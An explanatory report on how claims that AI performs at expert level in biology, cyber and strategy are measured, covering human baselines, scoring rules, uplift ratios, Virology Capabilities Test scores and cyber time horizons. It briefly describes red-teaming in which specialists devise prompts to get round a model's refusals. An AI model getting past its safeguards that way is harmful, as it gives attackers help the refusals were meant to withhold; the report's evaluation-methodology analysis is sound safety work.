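# Expert-Equivalent Performance Estimates for AI in Biology, Cyber and Strategy Tasks

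## What it means to say an AI performs at expert level

An expert-equivalence claim is a claim that an AI system does a particular set of tasks as well as a particular group of human experts under particular conditions. AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers make such claims about biology, cyber operations and strategy, but they often leave out the tasks, the experts or the conditions. If a company announces only that its model works "at PhD level", two readers can both accept the claim but understand it quite differently.

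The wording matters because developers use comparisons with experts and novices in their safety frameworks, which set out the protections that different AI abilities require. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known threats. It can reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have robust safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development if the model is Critical. It commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar pair of thresholds. The lower one concerns help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate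 science degree, and the higher one concerns AI that can "functionally substitute" for expertise that perhaps only a few hundred people have.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, designates Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cyber. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to redraft the framework, so the 2025 definitions of these levels may not last.

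### The choices inside a claim

Most claims of expert-equivalent performance rest on a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. Evaluators must choose the tasks, the people, the time and tools each side gets, the scoring method, and which summary of the human scores to compare the AI with. Each choice can change whether the AI is judged to perform at expert level.

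A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and an AI that matches experts on a biology benchmark has matched them at those tasks. Whether it has matched them at biology depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments on people who use AI, describes two ways a test can lack construct validity. The test may cover only the part of the work that AI makes easier, as when a written exam on laboratory technique omits hands-on lab work. Or the score may rise for reasons unrelated to the ability, for instance because graders reward fluent or long answers.

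Task labels cause a related confusion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, calls a cyber task "expert-level" if it typically requires more than ten years of experience, and dates the first model able to complete such tasks to 2025. Completing some of these tasks is a weaker achievement than completing as many as a person with that much experience would.

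The meaning of "expert" varies just as much. For its biology and chemistry questions, the UK AI Security Institute recruited PhD holders in relevant topics "or equivalent professionals", a group that could include someone with four or more years in biosecurity policy. That panel is reasonable for a broad test, but it is very different from the few hundred world-leading specialists in Anthropic's higher threshold. A model could comfortably outperform the panel, and the result could reveal little about how it compares with those specialists. A test that covers many subfields also puts the human experts at a disadvantage, because most of the questions fall outside each person's specialty, while the AI has been trained on some material about all of the subfields.

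Comparisons between AI and experts also depend on the resources each had, such as whether the experts could use a search engine or consult a colleague, how long they had, and how many attempts the AI got. It increasingly matters whether the humans had AI as well. *Principles and Guidelines*, drawing on earlier work at the research organisation RAND, points out that many capability thresholds don't specify this. The two big frameworks do set a reference point for some of their biological thresholds, but they use different ones. OpenAI compares its novice with a person who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic suggests, for its higher threshold, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Neither reference point describes a biologist working today with a current model.

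The choice of scoring rule can change the result even when nobody disputes the marks. Suppose graders mark laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) out of ten. An expert writes two and gets 9 and 3, while the AI writes two and gets 6 and 6. Both average 6, so they tie. If the graders instead count the protocols that reach a pass mark of 5, the AI does better, with two passes to the expert's one.

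A reader can check these choices only if the developer reports them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, asks developers to report the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, the performance statistics, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. It also asks developers to name the specific fields of expertise if they call a baseline "expert", and to explain why if they have no baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable gaps.

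### A toy case

Whether an AI performs at expert level can depend on how we summarize the experts' performance. Suppose an AI solves six out of ten tasks. Experts working alone solve five on average, the best of them solves eight, and a team of experts working together solves nine.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The AI beats the average expert | True | 6 against 5 |
| The AI beats the best expert | False | 6 against 8 |
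| The AI matches a team of experts | False | 6 against 9 |
| The AI beats most experts | Unknown | The average does not fix the spread |
| The AI can do whatever an expert can do | False | The best expert solves at least two tasks that the AI fails |

"The AI performs at expert level" could stand for any row of the table, which is the trouble with it.

Scoring better than the average expert, as in the fourth row, doesn't necessarily mean scoring better than most experts, though people often confuse the two. Suppose five experts score 8, 7, 7, 2 and 1. Their average is 5, but the AI, which scores 6, beats only two of them. If the experts instead score 8, 5, 4, 4 and 4, their average is still 5, but the AI beats four of them. A percentile claim therefore requires the individual scores, which is one reason to publish them.

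The last row follows from counting. The AI fails four tasks and the best expert fails two, so the expert can do at least two of the tasks the AI fails. The totals do not show how far the two sets of solved tasks overlap, which may matter more than the score to anyone worried about what a person can do with the AI's help. If the AI solves both of the tasks the best expert fails, the two together can solve all ten. If the expert can already solve all six of the tasks the AI solves, the AI adds nothing except perhaps speed.

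Two further cautions apply even to the row marked "true". First, ten tasks is a very small sample. If they are a random draw from a larger pool, six successes out of ten is compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a true success rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, which includes the rates of both the average expert and the best one. Second, the six may depend on how many attempts the AI was allowed. If the testers gave it ten tries at each task and counted any success, its score on first tries might be four, which would be below the average expert's as well.

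### Five meanings of "as good as an expert"

So far, expert-level performance has meant that the AI and the experts take the same test and get the same score. On the UK AI Security Institute's open-ended biology questions, models first reached the expert baseline in 2024 and have since scored well above it. But matching experts on a hard test can still mean a low score. The experts scored 38% on these questions, so a model that only matched them would also have missed more than half of the marks.

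Expert level can also mean that judges rate an AI's work as highly as an expert's, on tasks that have no answer key. The Institute uses this method to compare AI-written laboratory protocols with those of PhD-level experts, on a ten-point scale where a score below five means the protocol lacks an essential component. The judge is itself an AI system, and the Institute has tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check whether the ratings are accurate. This check is useful because the judge can assess only the written protocol.

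A claim of equal task length uses the time humans need for a task to measure what an AI can do. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human needs, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. On the Institute's cyber tasks, the time horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. At a 50% success rate, an AI with a one-hour horizon still fails about half of the one-hour tasks. The Institute took the task lengths from experts' estimates, so nobody had necessarily timed a person doing the tasks.

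Replacing an expert is much more demanding, because a job includes parts that no test covers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusually explicit about replacement. One way for a model to meet it is to be able to substitute fully for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement mentions a "mid-career research engineer", but it requires only that the model have the same effect as giving every researcher such an engineer as an assistant, so a model could reach it without being able to replace anyone.

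OpenAI's wording refers to uplift, the difference between what a person can do with the AI and what the same kind of person can do with other available tools. An uplift comparison need not involve an expert. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, had non-experts write protocols for a virology procedure, some with frontier models and some with the internet alone, and the odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI. A beginner can get a great deal of uplift from an AI well below expert level, while an expert may get very little even from an AI that performs as well as they do.

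### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Organisations do not agree on the word. *Principles and Guidelines* finds RAND using "uplift" for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK institute reserving it for help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, in 2024, applying it to the change from one model version to the next. Even with a single definition there remain two ways to put a number on it. Write *p*₀ for the chance of success with other tools and *p*₁ for the chance with the AI. Then

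difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀  and  ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀.

A "fivefold uplift" can describe very different increases in the chance of success. An AI that raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.5% provides a fivefold uplift, and so does one that raises it from 20% to 100%, but the first increase is 0.4 percentage points and the second is 80. Out of a thousand people who try, the first AI raises the number who succeed from one to five, and the second raises it from 200 to 1,000.

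The difference is the quantity that feeds into estimates of harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model the expected harm from one type of attack as the number of attempts, times the probability of success, times the harm per success, and they obtain the AI's contribution by subtracting the same product without AI. If attempts and harm per success stay fixed at *N* and *h*, the added harm is

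*N* × *h* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Using that formula requires the starting rate as well as the ratio. A fivefold rise may be trivial, but even a rise of 0.4 points may be grave if *h* is very large.

The Institute's 4.7 is a third kind of number, an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 10% chance has odds of about 0.11. If a hypothetical 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would give a success rate of about 34% with AI, or 3.4 times the starting rate. With a hypothetical starting rate of 50%, the result would be about 82%, or only 1.6 times the starting rate. Reading "4.7x" as "4.7 times as many people succeed" therefore overstates the effect unless success was rare to begin with. The Institute's confidence interval is also wide, from 2.8 to 7.9.

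Researchers can look for uplift in a red-team exercise, a structured test in which people play an adversary, with or without the AI, and assessors judge what they produce. In the Institute's "expert red-teaming", by contrast, specialists may attack the AI system's own safeguards, for instance by devising prompts that get round its refusals. This tests how well the safeguards hold but doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain by getting past them.

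### Two senses of "elicitation"

Model elicitation, the effort put into prompts, tools and computing budget to get the best performance from an AI system, can raise scores substantially. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in late 2024, the best outside scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools or split up a task) raised average success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with minimal scaffolding, although that gap has since shown signs of closing. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

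An AI scores lower when testers do too little to elicit its best performance. A finding that an AI falls short of experts is therefore reliable only if the elicitation was thorough, but weak elicitation can't explain a finding that it beats them. Bored or hurried experts cause the opposite error, because they lower the human baseline and make the AI look stronger relative to experts than it is.

Expert elicitation, unlike model elicitation, is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements, with ranges, from human experts. It produces opinions about quantities that nobody has measured, such as the chance that a novice with AI help would complete some project. A single estimate can draw on both kinds of elicitation. Anterola and colleagues base part of their cyber model on AI performance in a cyber range, a simulated computer network where multi-step attacks can be attempted safely.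 The computing budget given to the AI in that range is part of model elicitation. Many of the other inputs are the researchers' own illustrative guesses, which they want to replace, partly with figures from expert elicitation.

### What counts as a strategy task

In this report, strategy tasks are military, political and business planning against opponents or under uncertainty, together with forecasting, which means putting probabilities on future events. Examples include a staff officer's plan for a wargame and a company's response to a rival's price cut. The three categories that OpenAI's framework tracks most closely are biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Strategy is not one of them, so a claim that a model plans as well as a general does not trigger safeguards under that framework the way a biology result can.

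Each part of an expert-equivalence claim is harder to define in strategy. A question about an enzyme has a fixed answer, but the merit of a plan depends on what the opponent does next, and an opponent with the same training may anticipate the plan. Credentials are an unreliable guide to expertise, because a general or an executive with a good record may owe some of it to luck. Forecasting is at least easy to score, because each forecast can be checked against whether the event happened.

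## Biology benchmarks: comparing AI scores with those of experts

One of the most widely used comparisons between AI systems and expert biologists is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of 322 questions about laboratory experiments and how to troubleshoot them. SecureBio, a non-profit, published its results in 2025. Expert virologists average about 22% on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scores about 61%. The details of the test support a striking claim about the AI's troubleshooting ability, but a weaker one than that it is nearly three times as good as a virologist.

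### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio chose troubleshooting because laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, skill acquired through practice that written instructions do not fully convey. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation recruited virologists by email and by talking to dozens of people at the annual meeting of the American Society of Virology. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions based on their own lab work. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next.

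Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. SecureBio then had non-experts try the questions using web search, and discarded the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text alone. SecureBio deliberately omitted general molecular biology and some virology it considered too hazardous.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer format in which each question has four to ten statements and the test-taker must select all the true ones. Anyone who misses a true statement or selects a false one gets no credit for that question. The chance of getting a question right by random guessing is 1 in 16 with four statements and about 1 in 1,000 with ten.

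This scoring rule makes modest differences in knowledge look large. Suppose every question had six statements, and a virologist judged each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The virologist would get all six right about 22.5% of the time (0.78⁶). An AI that judged each statement correctly 92% of the time would get all six right about 61% of the time (0.92⁶). The AI's score would be nearly three times the virologist's, but that ratio would poorly describe the gap between 92% and 78% accuracy on individual statements. This is only an illustration, because the real questions vary in length and the judgements on one question are surely not independent, but it reproduces the published scores quite well.

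### What the experts did

About three dozen virologists took portions of the test to provide the human baseline, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio gave each expert questions they had not seen before, tailored to their declared areas of expertise. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource, including the internet, except AI language models and colleagues. They scored 22.1% on average.

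Tailoring the questions removes the disadvantage specialists have on broad tests. But because different experts answered different questions, their scores are not directly comparable with one another or with the AI's score on the full test. SecureBio therefore also scored the AI on the exact questions each expert had answered and counted how many experts the AI beat.

The ban on consulting colleagues is harder to defend. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls that, as a doctoral student, he would take a failed experiment to several colleagues, show them images and his lab notebook, and ask what to try next. He says the VCT simulates this experience, yet its human baseline measures virologists who were not allowed to have those conversations. That is a reasonable standard for what one expert working alone knows, but a laboratory group deciding whether to rely on an AI would want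 to know how it compares with asking colleagues.

### Scores from 2024 to late 2026

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first AI system to beat the median virologist. It was released in February 2024, about a year before SecureBio published the comparison. Scores have risen steadily since.

| AI system | Date | Score on the full test | Against individual experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | Better than 75% |
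| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | Better than 81% |
| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | Better than 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | April 2026 | 52.0% | Better than all |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | Better than all |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% | Far above the median |

The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026). SecureBio tested several variants of the model, and the 61% is from one without OpenAI's biological content filters. The score also excludes any question the model refused to answer. It therefore measures the model's knowledge, and a member of the public using the filtered version might get much less help.

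GPT-6.2 Astra scored roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship from September, and did slightly better on SecureBio's test about particular human pathogens. But it did worse on SecureBio's molecular biology test and on World Class Biology, a set of 96 questions about rare specialist knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the model remained highly capable but was not a clear improvement.

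### Why published scores differ

Published scores for recent models range from about 52% to 61%, partly because they describe different models. SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0% on the full test in April 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra came seven months later.

Hindustan Times reported scores of 55% to 61% for "the latest models" in an article that appears to date from spring 2026, when the best score SecureBio had recorded on the full test was 52%. The article doesn't name the models or the version of the test. SecureBio charts the text-only questions separately from the full set and sometimes excludes refusals, so the newspaper's range probably reflects either text-only scores or scores that exclude refusals.

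The matching 52% scores for GPT-5.5 and Beam, an unrelated model, can also mislead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam's score with an expert average of 21.1%, while SecureBio's own chart uses 21.6% and its 2025 figure was 22.1%. The different expert averages suggest that the Beam team used a different selection of questions, in which case the matching scores are a coincidence.

Refusals can shift a score by several points. If a model refuses 10 questions out of 100 and gets 54 of the other 90 right, its score is 54% when refusals count as failures and 60% when the testers leave them out. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating what the model could do without its safeguards, but the questions it answers may be easier than the ones it refuses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's human pathogen test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the remainder, so the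 comparison is very weak evidence of which model is more knowledgeable.

The software around a model also affects its score. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the 54% for the model without Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The report also puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 68% on World Class Biology, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. Two months earlier, SecureBio had scored a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 at 53.2% on the same test. These two scores for nominally the same model differ by about six points, twice the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the VCT.

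SecureBio now runs every model in the same configuration and reports the scores on a public dashboard. Comparing models using these scores is much more reliable than comparing figures from separate reports.

### One expert or several

GPT-6.2 Astra scores well above the average virologist, and SecureBio had already found that GPT-5.5 outscored every individual expert who took the test. But Hindustan Times describes scores of 55% to 61% as on a par with teams of the top human virologists, though it doesn't report the teams' scores or explain how they worked.

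The earlier illustration shows that the claim is at least plausible. If virologists each judge a statement correctly 78% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 88% of the time in a group of three and about 93% in a group of five. On questions that require judging six statements correctly, the group of three would score about 45% and the group of five about 63%, so five ordinary specialists would match the best AI. Real colleagues trained on the same textbooks share some mistakes, so they would gain less from voting, but they could also gain more by discussing the problem.

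Each official answer is the consensus of a few virologists, so that consensus scores 100% by definition, and GPT-6.2 Astra departs from it on about 39% of the questions. SecureBio was surprised by how poorly individual experts identified the consensus. It thinks AI systems have absorbed scattered knowledge from papers, online forums and patents, and so give something like the wisdom of a crowd. If that is right, the test compares one person with a rough average of many people, which makes the person's lower score less surprising.

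### How much can 36 experts tell us?

The figure "better than 94% of experts" is less precise than it sounds because it comes from a small panel. If there were 36 experts, o3 beat 34 of them, which is 94.4%. The other published percentiles also fit a panel of that size, since 29 out of 36 is 81% and 27 out of 36 is 75%.

Suppose the 36 were a random sample of all such virologists. The textbook margin of error works badly near 100% (here it would run to 102%), so a better choice is the Wilson interval, which for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n* is

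[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 34/36 and *n* = 36, this becomes (0.998 ± 0.092) / 1.107, or roughly 82% to 98%. So o3 may have been better than about four in five virologists, or better than nearly all of them. Beating all 36, as later models seem to have done, is still compatible with losing to one virologist in ten.

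Each expert's own score is also uncertain. An expert with a true success rate of 22% who answers 20 questions would typically score between about 5% and 40%. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, and SecureBio notes that this person had answered only two questions in their field. Two questions are too few to conclude that an expert knows more than the model, or that the model has beaten an expert.

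The average is more reliable than the individual scores. If those scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of 36 of them would have a margin of error of about 4 points. The true average would then lie between roughly 18% and 26%, too far below 61% for sampling error to plausibly explain the gap. The bigger worry is that the experts were not a random sample. SecureBio recruited them through a conference and by email, and virologists who agree to take a difficult test may be better or worse than those who decline.

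### ProtocolQA, where experts came out ahead

The result was less favourable to AI on a version of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about errors in laboratory protocols. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's broad multiple-choice benchmark for biology research. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, explain that the question writers introduced mistakes into published protocols and asked the test-taker to spot them. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial mistakes resemble the ones people make in practice, and point out that someone working from a published protocol could look up the correct version.

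By June 2025, Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench largely saturated, meaning that the leading models scored too highly for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI had meanwhile removed the answer options from ProtocolQA and required short written answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that OpenAI did this to make the test harder and more realistic. On this open-ended version, the expert baseline is 54%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, scored 43.8%.

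On the VCT, o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the experts. GPT-5.3 Codex got the same score on another troubleshooting test, but there it was about ten points below the expert baseline of 54%. This difference is a good reason to ignore any score quoted without a baseline. The kind of baseline also matters. If the 54% is the pooled answer of several experts, GPT-5.3 Codex could score below it and still be better than most of them individually. GPT-5.3 Codex is also several releases old, so a newer model may have closed the gap.

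The newest models don't do well at everything. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test GPT-6.2 Astra on open-ended thinking about biological threats. The experts judged it weak at combining known concepts into anything creative or novel. Two people's opinions are weak evidence compared with results on 322 questions, but they concern an ability that a test with fixed answers can't measure.

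### The UK institute's comparisons

Models now also outscore the PhD-level panel that the UK AI Security Institute recruited for its open-ended questions. The questions, over 280 each for biology and chemistry, cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, interpreting software output and general knowledge. The panel scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

By late 2025, the best models scored about 60% above the biology baseline of 38%. This is a relative difference, so their score was about 61% (1.6 × 38%). On the troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% in biology, and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, or roughly 80% to 85%.

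The Institute also wrote questions that include photographs and mimic what a beginner in a laboratory might ask, such as how to identify colonies in a petri dish or deal with contamination. Until mid-2025 the models' answers were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. Then a model beat the experts for the first time, on tasks where the experts scored between 42% and 64%. The virologists who took the VCT did much worse than these experts, getting four out of five questions wrong, so the AI's lead is not limited to tests that specialists find as hard as the VCT.

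Results were more mixed in another of the Institute's tests, in which AI systems had to design plasmids (circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering). Models had become good at finding the right sequences in online databases, but they struggled to produce a complete design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

### Objections to the expert comparisons

The experts may not have tried hard enough, since a virologist with little at stake may give up on a difficult question after ten minutes. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology tasks, recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, checked their résumés, allowed up to five hours per task and paid $200 for each one finished. The researchers also took screenshots and compared submissions with AI answers to detect AI use. Although the payment rewarded completion rather than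 accuracy, this was a more serious attempt than some to get experts' best work. GPT-5.5 still beat the median expert on all three of the tasks that SecureBio used. On the VCT, the experts' average would have to rise from 22% to 61% to remove the AI's lead, which seems too much to expect from better motivation alone.

Another complaint is that the questions were chosen to be difficult for people. The contributors did pick problems on which they thought a scientist without experienced guidance was most likely to fail, so a score of 22% on the VCT doesn't mean that virologists usually get their work wrong. The objection is weaker against the comparison between AI and experts, because SecureBio's filter removed questions that a non-expert could answer by searching the web, and those are presumably easy for an AI too. The selection may still favour AI if the remaining questions depend more on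 broad reading than on deep but narrow experience in a single laboratory.

A high score may reflect memory if the model saw the questions or answers during training, a problem known as contamination. LAB-Bench is at risk because its questions are public. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found a few of them in full online, and a model's training data could easily include the same pages. SecureBio has not publicly released the VCT's answers. It has also produced VCT-v2, an updated version with fewer shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. Its score should have fallen if it had relied heavily on clues in the wording of the original questions.

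Testing models on unpublished results is a more secure defence against memorised answers. OpenAI did this in an exploratory test called Bio-Probe, which Turner describes. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results, and the model had to estimate the probability that each experiment supported a given hypothesis. However, 21 results is a small number on which to base any conclusion.

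Multiple-choice questions are easier than open-ended ones because recognising a good answer is easier than thinking of one, and a scientist with a failed experiment doesn't get a list of options that includes the explanation. On ProtocolQA, models did very well with options to choose from but fell short of the experts without them, which suggests that the format matters. But models also beat the experts on World Class Biology and the UK AI Security Institute's questions, which both require written answers. Written answers are harder to mark, and the institute acknowledges that checking the quality of its AI judges remains a significant focus of its work. If AI judges give higher marks to the way AI systems write, part of the models' lead over the experts could come from the marking.

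The VCT still separates AI systems from each other, as the rise from 52% to 61% during 2026 shows. But it is already saturated for comparing them with individual experts, because the leading models beat every one of those experts. The same is true of SecureBio's human pathogen test, where *Beam Model Technical Report* shows all 13 models in its comparison scoring between 48% and 61%, against an expert score of 31%.

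Higher scores may also become harder to interpret. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI systems consistently gave a different answer from the official one, and it is not obvious which answer is correct. If the AI answers are correct, the test understates the systems' ability, and a perfect virologist would score below 100%. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) says that testing beyond human expert performance will need new tools.

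### Guidance on reporting a baseline

Several of these problems would be easier to assess if developers reported their baselines properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Wei and colleagues (2025), who complain that reports describe models as "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise. Its checklist includes details of the human sample and how the testers elicited people's performance, which covers the concern about effort. For tests graded by an AI, it also includes whether anyone compared the AI's grades with those of human or other automated graders.

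The checklist also includes the exact model version, the number of questions, the safeguards active during testing and the number of runs. With those items, a reader could have quickly worked out why one source gives 52% and another 61%. However, STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could satisfy it by fully and honestly describing a weak baseline, such as one taken from only five graduate students.

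STREAM asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, which is especially hard to do with the VCT. Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on a biology benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous, because benchmarks leave out so much of the real work. The VCT could help rule out a dangerous capability when most models scored below the experts. It no longer can, now that the leading models score far above them, and a further rise from 61% to 70% would do little to establish what a person could achieve with the model's help.

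## Cyber tasks: measuring AI by the time an expert needs

Biology evaluators mostly give an AI and human experts the same questions and compare their scores. Cyber evaluators more often grade each task by the years of experience or hours of work a person would need, and then find how far up that scale an AI can get. Hours are easier to picture than a benchmark score, and they have no maximum. But high values are hard to measure, and published estimates for a single recent model can differ by a factor of ten or more.

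Many cyber tests take their format from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants look for weaknesses in a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a short piece of hidden text, the flag. A computer can mark these tests by checking whether the flag is right.

### Skill tiers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its cyber tasks into four tiers by the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. Apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically require more than ten years. In July 2026, AISI described the lowest tier, "technical non-expert", as suited to someone like a data analyst, who has some technical skill but knows little about security.

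Models have moved up these tiers quickly. In late 2023 they completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks, and by late 2025 the best models averaged 50%. By spring 2026, according to the personal blog monkfrom.earth, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert tasks (±8.0 points), and Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access Anthropic model, passed 68.6% (±8.7). Those two scores are too close to rank. GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%, so its 19-point gap to GPT-5.5 is more likely to be real.

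A pass rate of 71% on expert tasks doesn't show that the AI outperforms experts, who might fail many of the tasks outside their own specialties. The tiers also have no units, so they don't show whether a model that has gone from apprentice to expert tasks has improved twofold or a hundredfold.

### First solve time

In a hacking competition, the first solve time of a challenge is the time from its release to the first correct answer by any team. Evaluators who reuse old challenges therefore get a measure of each challenge's difficulty without hiring anyone, and some risk modellers use first solve times as an input.

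The drawback of first solve time is that it measures only the fastest team, whose time depends on how many teams enter. Suppose the time a team needs for a challenge follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten hours. The fastest of *n* teams then needs 10/*n* hours on average, which is two hours if five teams enter and 12 minutes if fifty do, even though the challenge is equally difficult in both cases.

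Competition times can also be too long, because a team may spend the first day on other challenges while the clock runs. They can also understate the labour involved, since two hours on the clock may be eight hours of work if four teammates worked together. An AI that solves a challenge the quickest entrants finished in two hours has done something impressive, but that first solve time is hard to convert into an individual expert's working time.

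### Deriving a time horizon

A time horizon, by contrast, is based on how long a task typically takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For some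 tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses estimates instead.

METR then runs the AI on every task several times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs per task for the original measurements, and METR now does six. The final step is to fit a logistic curve (an S-shaped curve that runs between 0% and 100%) to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve is

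*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* log₂(*h*/*t*))),

where *β* is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half.

To find the 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, so

*β* log₂(*h*/*t*) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

With a slope of 0.7, log₂(*h*/*t*) is about 1.98, so the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about 1 hour. This slope roughly halves the odds of success each time the task length doubles. For this model, the odds are about 4 to 1 at one hour, 2 to 1 at two hours, even at four hours and 1 to 2 (a 33% chance of success) at eight hours.

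Real curves are often flatter than this. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses METR's data to give Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of only about 0.4. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had horizons of about 4.9 hours and 49 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon is therefore 2.4 times as long at 50% but only 1.4 times as long at 80%. METR finds that the two horizons have followed very similar trends over the years, but the improvement between two particular models can look large or modest depending on the success rate chosen.

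Someone who wants to leave an AI unsupervised might care more about 99% reliability. In the worked example, the 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. METR does not report horizons at that level because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

An AI's chance of completing a particular task can be far from 50%, even when the task's length matches the AI's 50% horizon. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is also based on how long tasks take human experts, not how long an AI can keep working. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

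### What the cyber horizons show

Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of offensive cyber tasks in June 2025 and found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of the time. Lyptus Research later did a larger study with 291 tasks, covering models released from 2019 (GPT-2) to early 2026. According to a summary at 4o4-ai, ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates. That is a respectable panel, but even if only one expert had judged each task, each expert would have had about 29 to judge.

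The Lyptus result for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex depended heavily on the computing budget. The Decoder reported a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours with ten million.

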